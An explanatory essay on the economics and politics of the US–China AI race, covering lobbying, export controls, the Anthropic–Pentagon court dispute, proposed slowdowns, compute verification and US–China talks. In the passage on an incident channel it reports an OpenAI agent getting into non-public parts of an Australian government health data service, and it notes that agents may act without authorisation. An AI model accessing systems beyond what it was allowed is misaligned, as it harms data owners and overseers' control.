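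### Who pays for a disaster

Suppose a company worth $500 billion can release a model that will earn it $10 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and its expected net gain is $5 billion. For society as a whole, the expected damage is $20 billion, so the expected net loss is $10 billion.

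With these numbers, the company can expect to gain from the release as long as the chance of disaster is below 2 percent, but society can expect to gain only if the chance is below 0.5 percent. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect more than the defendant owns. The gap is wider if victims cannot prove which model harmed them, since the company may then pay nothing. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for more of the risk in advance, but insurers would struggle to cover a loss of $2 trillion.

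The example leaves out what customers gain. If they valued the model at $15 billion more than they paid for it, society's expected gain from the release would be $5 billion. Innovators usually keep only a small share of the value they create, so a company may also be too cautious and hold back a product that would help many people but earn it little. The example also treats society as a single country. If half the damage fell abroad, the company's own country would break even, and its government might allow a release that was bad for the world.

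Competition gives the company another reason to take the risk, since holding back may only hand customers to a rival.

Developers' commercial interests also differ from the nation's. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that technology companies will try to build and sell AI outside the US-China rivalry because they want open markets everywhere. At home, a developer would prefer no close competitors, but its customers do better when several companies sell similar models cheaply.

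### How companies have used the China argument

Technology companies often tell Washington that China will win the AI race unless the companies get what they want. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces this argument. Lu drew on the paper for an article in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The article follows the argument from 2017 onwards through congressional testimony, advertisements, policy proposals and campaign spending, and compares what companies asked for with the contracts and policies that followed. The researchers conclude that the industry invoked the race to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

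In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument against regulation in 2018, when the Senate called him to testify after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Rendall and colleagues report that he still held a similar view in August 2026, when he wrote of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

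Defence suppliers used the argument to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post in January 2025, Wang told Trump that America must win the AI war and linked to a five-point plan. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale, became Trump's science adviser.

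OpenAI's 2025 proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and use it to support every policy request. The company asked for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government and looser copyright rules for training data. Looser copyright rules could spare OpenAI from paying authors and publishers, which would save it money whether or not the change helped the United States compete with China.

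Opponents also invoked China against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

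China's own rules can also serve as an argument against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia AI, cautioning Congress against adopting regulations like China's.

### How much the argument explains

These examples show that companies used the China argument and often got what they wanted, but not that the argument persuaded anyone. Officials who already feared China might have made the same decisions without hearing from the companies. To measure the argument's effect, researchers would need to compare these requests with similar ones that did not mention China. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, doubts that rivalry with China drives most American policy. He thinks people overemphasise the rivalry because it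 is a simple explanation for more complicated economic motives.

Companies also use other arguments, and lobbying, to influence governments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The AI Accountability Lab's summary of the study lists the claim that regulation stifles innovation among the most common methods. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) reports that spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025. Much of the lobbying comes from outside the technology industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts 1,448 lobbyists for software and services companies in 2025, 30 percent of all lobbyists who worked on AI.

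The companies can reply that an argument may be both profitable and true. OpenAI describes a contest between AI built on democratic principles and authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party, and someone who believes that has good reason to want American companies to grow. Lu accepts that some advocates are sincere. Her own publication is also connected to the debate. Her article discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and a Georgetown University research centre that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on export controls.

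### Nvidia, Anthropic and chip sales to China

Companies have asked for opposite policies on chip exports in the name of the national interest. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wanted stricter controls so that democracies would keep their advantage. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, opposed tightening them.

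Nvidia and Anthropic each hold a position that suits its business. Nvidia makes money from chips no matter who buys them. Anthropic sells no chips, competes with cheap Chinese models and has to buy computing power, so it gains if more of the supply stays in the United States. A government therefore cannot determine which company is right from their self-interest.

Nvidia got much of what it wanted. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but reversed the decision that summer. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the reversal angered national security experts in Washington. In December the administration also allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200.

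The government also arranged to take a share of the revenue, 15 percent for the H20 and 25 percent for the H200. A president could show voters that money immediately, whereas a shorter American lead would be hard to measure and might appear only years later. The arrangement moved the government's financial interest closer to Nvidia's and further from the security interest that the controls were meant to serve.

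There is a strategic case for the sales, even though they reduce the American lead in computing power. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own chips. Beijing seemed to share part of his reasoning when it discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the chips that Washington allowed.

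A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its arguments. Amodei says Anthropic passed up several hundred million dollars in revenue by barring companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. This is Anthropic's own figure, and the ban may also have made it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers. Still, a company that cared only about this year's sales would not have imposed the ban.

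### Who decides how the military uses AI

Early in 2026 the defence department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or in weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

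The department threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would restrict its use by defence contractors. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out the contradiction in treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

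Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on 27 February, and Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March. They told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The letter Anthropic received was narrower and applied only when customers used Claude directly in work for the department, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

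Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The California court found the evidence "slim". In August it ruled that the designation under the first law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

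The two cases ended differently partly because they involved different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the other case covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court decided that the department did not have to prove bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the judges relied on: Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

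The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company had criticised it in public.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

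The government has a serious argument. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology is a danger even if it means no harm. Amodei is not an elected official, and commanders need to know before a battle whether their software will work.

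But the department could have met that need by buying from someone else, and OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with it. Barring contractors from using Claude put pressure on Anthropic that a simple refusal to buy would not have. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former officials warned that companies will stop adopting safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. The officials also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos for cyber security. By September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven, its system for finding targets.

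In this dispute the developer wanted more caution than the state did, which is the reverse of the usual worry about private companies. The government's interests can also differ from the nation's, since Americans would be the targets of any domestic surveillance. Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding which uses are lawful, rather than leaving that decision to a defence secretary or a chief executive.

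### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

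An agreement without penalties barely changes the calculation for the company in the $500 billion example. If the auditor finds a 1 percent chance of disaster, the company still expects to gain $5 billion from the release. The audit could still reveal risks that managers had missed or give directors a reason to object. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might also face a claim that it deceived its customers. But these effects depend on how independent the auditor is and how much the public learns. The accord suits companies that want to look responsible but keep control over their releases, and a president who wants to show concern about safety without passing a law.

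### Do calls for caution protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect the leading developers of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". An editorial in Mint cites analysts at the financial data company PitchBook, who regard the calls for safety as market tactics. The editorial adds that dramatic hints of AI's power help support high valuations.

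Rules can favour large companies. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20 percent. PitchBook's analysts expect audits and complex rules to be especially hard on start-ups that release open-weight models.

A general slowdown could benefit the leaders even without such rules. Suppose four companies each spend $30 billion a year on keeping up with one another, and none pulls ahead. If all four cut their spending by a third, each saves $10 billion a year and keeps its place. Companies in an ordinary industry that agreed to do this would be forming a cartel, and their customers would get slower improvement and probably higher prices.

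But if only the leaders slowed down, cheap substitutes would catch up and force them to lower their prices. Mint cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the best open-weight models are 4.4 months behind the best American closed ones. The suspicion is therefore more convincing when a company wants rules for everyone than when it offers to slow itself down.

The leaders' record on regulation does not fit the theory neatly either. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but within 15 months OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. A company that expected rules to protect it from competitors would have little reason to fight them. Altman seems instead to support regulation in general but resist any particular rule that would bind OpenAI.

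Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, was written to spare small firms. The law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic can also point to the revenue it gave up in China, its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the training it paused. None of this proves that its motives are pure, since a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. But whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting SB 53, a law that exempts start-ups from its heaviest duties does little to keep them out of the market.

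## What else could a state do?

A government that chooses not to race still has to decide how fast its own companies should develop AI, what to ask of its rivals, and how to protect its people from AI built elsewhere. The main proposals fall into four groups, and a state could combine several.

| Option | What it asks of the state | What it assumes about rivals | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
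| Slow down but stay ahead | Make its companies slow down together and limit rivals' access to chips | They stay behind while it slows | The lead runs out before the safety work is done |
| Agree on limits | Accept limits and inspections itself | They want limits enough to accept inspections too | A rival cheats in secret or drags out the talks |
| Compete on use and defence | Pay for training, faster procurement and repairs to weak systems | None of them can gain a decisive advantage | Somebody builds AI that no defence can stop |
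| Do more safety work, alone or jointly | Pay for research and share some of it | They use the results to be more careful | They ignore the results or use them to build stronger models |

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it.

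If AI companies agreed to slow down, evaluators could assure each one that its competitors were holding back too. Such an agreement needs the state's help, because competitors that agree to delay better products may be breaking antitrust law. Congress could exempt safety agreements from that law, or a regulator could set one pace for every company.

The usual objection is that a country loses its lead if it slows only its own developers. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. By then American developers have taken twelve months to make six months' progress, which gives them six extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but add the same six months in total.

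This calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's, but Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too. If their pace fell to three-quarters of its present level, the American lead would last two years and the slowdown would gain a year. Tighter chip controls could gain more time, though they would also make China less willing to cooperate on the third step.

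A government would also need to know how large its lead was. Estimates for 2026 run from about four to eight months, so a government that planned to use eight could fall behind halfway through. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumed that a strong international agreement could stretch development over about ten years, while a company using its own lead would have only months.

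### What an agreement could limit

States have sometimes reached agreement by limiting only the activities they could check. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections.

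An AI agreement could limit computing power in a similar way, but the United States and China would argue about where to set the limits. Equal ceilings on total computing power would eliminate America's sevenfold advantage, while ceilings based on what each country has now would keep China behind permanently. A ceiling on the size of any single training run might be easier to accept, because it would be the same for both countries and American companies could still use their extra chips to serve customers.

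Governments could also agree on rules for developers. In a Caixin column of 24 November 2026, Gilad Abiri suggests that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both countries could keep advancing under such rules, so they would give up less than if they agreed to limit development.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed preparing for an agreement before governments are ready to sign one. Governments would decide in advance what evidence would show that an intelligence explosion was starting. When that evidence appeared, the United States would pause frontier development for about a month and invite other countries to a convention to draft treaties. The United States could pause for that long without losing its lead, but a month is very short for the negotiations. The conference that finished the United Nations Charter in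 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had already agreed on much of the text.

### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would have to locate the chips and then determine what the chips were being used for. To locate them, they could look for the construction sites and energy use that Katzke and Futerman expect would reveal a secret project.

Training an advanced AI model takes a large amount of equipment. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of that size would occupy about 21,000 H100s for three months and draw roughly 30 megawatts, including cooling.

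*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellite images, energy data, customs records and whistleblowers without its rival's permission, but it needs permission to inspect data centres and chip factories. Other methods would use the chips themselves to report their location or the work they were doing.

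Governments could start on the first group now, and on inspections as soon as both sides agreed to them. Satellites can find the largest data centres, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could start with those companies' records. But smuggling and secondhand sales make the records incomplete. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors could account for 98 percent of them, the missing 20,000 would be almost enough for a training run the size of GPT-5's.

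Checking what known chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that inspectors compare snapshots from a random sample of chips with the training the owner declared. If 1 percent of the chips had worked on a forbidden model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But sampling cannot catch chips that inspectors don't know about. Developers also now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers, and chips doing this look much like chips serving customers.

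Each country would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, so Beijing is unlikely to accept American chips that report on their users. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggest using several independent checks, including separate devices attached to the chips. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.

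### What better algorithms do to the checks

Inspections become less effective as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 21,000 chips today would need about 2,600 in two years and 330 in four. Those 330 chips would use less than half a megawatt and fit in one large room.

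Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and more universities and ordinary businesses. Negotiators could also try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

Still, a cheat with a few hundred chips might train a dangerous model but could not run millions of copies to automate research, as a large developer could. Limits on computing power would therefore remain useful against a secret intelligence explosion for longer than against a single dangerous model. They would give governments some years to find better safeguards but could not keep a given capability out of reach forever.

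### The US–China dialogue

The US and China have so far agreed in writing to little more than talking about AI and warning each other of incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said "in November".

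The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI has admitted that one of its agents got into non-public parts of an Australian government health data service. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to share them.

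China's interests overlap with these plans. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted a shared definition of major risks, rules on what each side must report and how soon, and consequences for failing to report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

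Progress since September has been slow. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or which incidents would count. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes it. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

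It is still unconfirmed whether the exchange due in November took place. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both sides had agreed to meet on the 27th, but it published that report before the date.

### Would Beijing cheat or stall?

Sceptics expect Beijing to use the talks to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks the Chinese leadership's goal in this year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States to believe it can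 catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now.

Cheating also has a strong precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections. A secret AI project could be even more tempting, because it might give a state a decisive advantage before anyone noticed.

The best alternative to racing is to make restraint depend on inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. They did not need to trust each other to begin. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew, but by then the inspections had helped to remove a whole class of weapons.

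Stalling does less damage than cheating if the United States doesn't slow down until inspections begin. Washington would lose only its diplomats' time, although both countries would still face the dangers of a race while they talked. They could reduce this risk by taking small steps in turn, an approach Kennedy used in 1963. Washington might open one data centre to Chinese inspectors, for example, and a second only if Beijing opened one to American inspectors.

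China also has reasons to distrust the United States. According to HeadTopics, a new American rule restricted Chinese access to advanced chips on the same day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing could reasonably fear that Washington would accept limits on AI only while they preserved the American lead. An agreement would have to protect each side from cheating by the other and offer China something better than staying behind the United States permanently.

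Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a moderate lead could help diplomacy, provided Washington used it for that purpose.

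### Competing on use and defence

A state can strengthen its position without an agreement by using AI better and making its systems harder to attack. Training people better and speeding up procurement would give the country more of the economic gains, and could help the armed forces more than a slightly better model would.

Defensive work also has the advantage of threatening no one. A rival has no reason to fear a hospital that repairs its software or a power company that practises restarting its grid after a cyberattack. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against lists of dangerous sequences, which would make it harder for terrorists to misuse AI in biology. This screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, since a terrorist needs just one that doesn't. It would help whether the dangerous model was American, Chinese or freely available.

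In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to protect the country from dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, which lends his argument some support, but a government could lose much of the benefit of a lead by neglecting ordinary maintenance.

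Adoption and resilience can also conflict. Each AI agent with access to a bank's accounts or a ministry's files gives attackers another target, and may do something nobody authorised. A country that adopted AI quickly would have to limit what agents can access and make sure people can still work without them.

This approach assumes that a country can defend itself with models somewhat weaker than the best. That looks reasonable today, since Hugging Face defended itself with a model that was months behind the frontier. The assumption would be wrong if a rival could build a superintelligence that overcame every defence, so anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage will still want either to build it first or to make sure that nobody does.

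### Safety work, alone or shared

Rendall and colleagues propose that a state raise its own safety standards or share safety research with rivals. A state can raise its own standards without trusting its rivals. More careful testing reduces the chance of an accident at home, whatever China does, and other countries get part of the benefit without contributing. The extra computing power needed can be modest. The monitoring at OpenAI, for example, added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. But a country with strict standards is still exposed to accidents elsewhere.

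Sharing research could also reduce that danger. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the electronic locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks. These made unauthorised use less likely and gave neither side a better weapon. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States refused, because detailed advice might have revealed too much about American warheads.

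AI safety research raises the same problem, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product or weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be safer subjects for joint work. Working together on verification would also prepare for an agreement, because each side is more likely to trust equipment it helped design.

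Better safety could encourage racing by making it look less dangerous. In the RAND example, when racing lowers each side's payoff by 20, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does the same, and both get 70. If shared research cut that loss to 5, each would do better by racing, and both would get 65. But if the two were already racing, the same research would raise each side's payoff from 50 to 65. Sharing safety research therefore helps most when rivals are racing anyway. When they are not, it is safest to combine it with limits.
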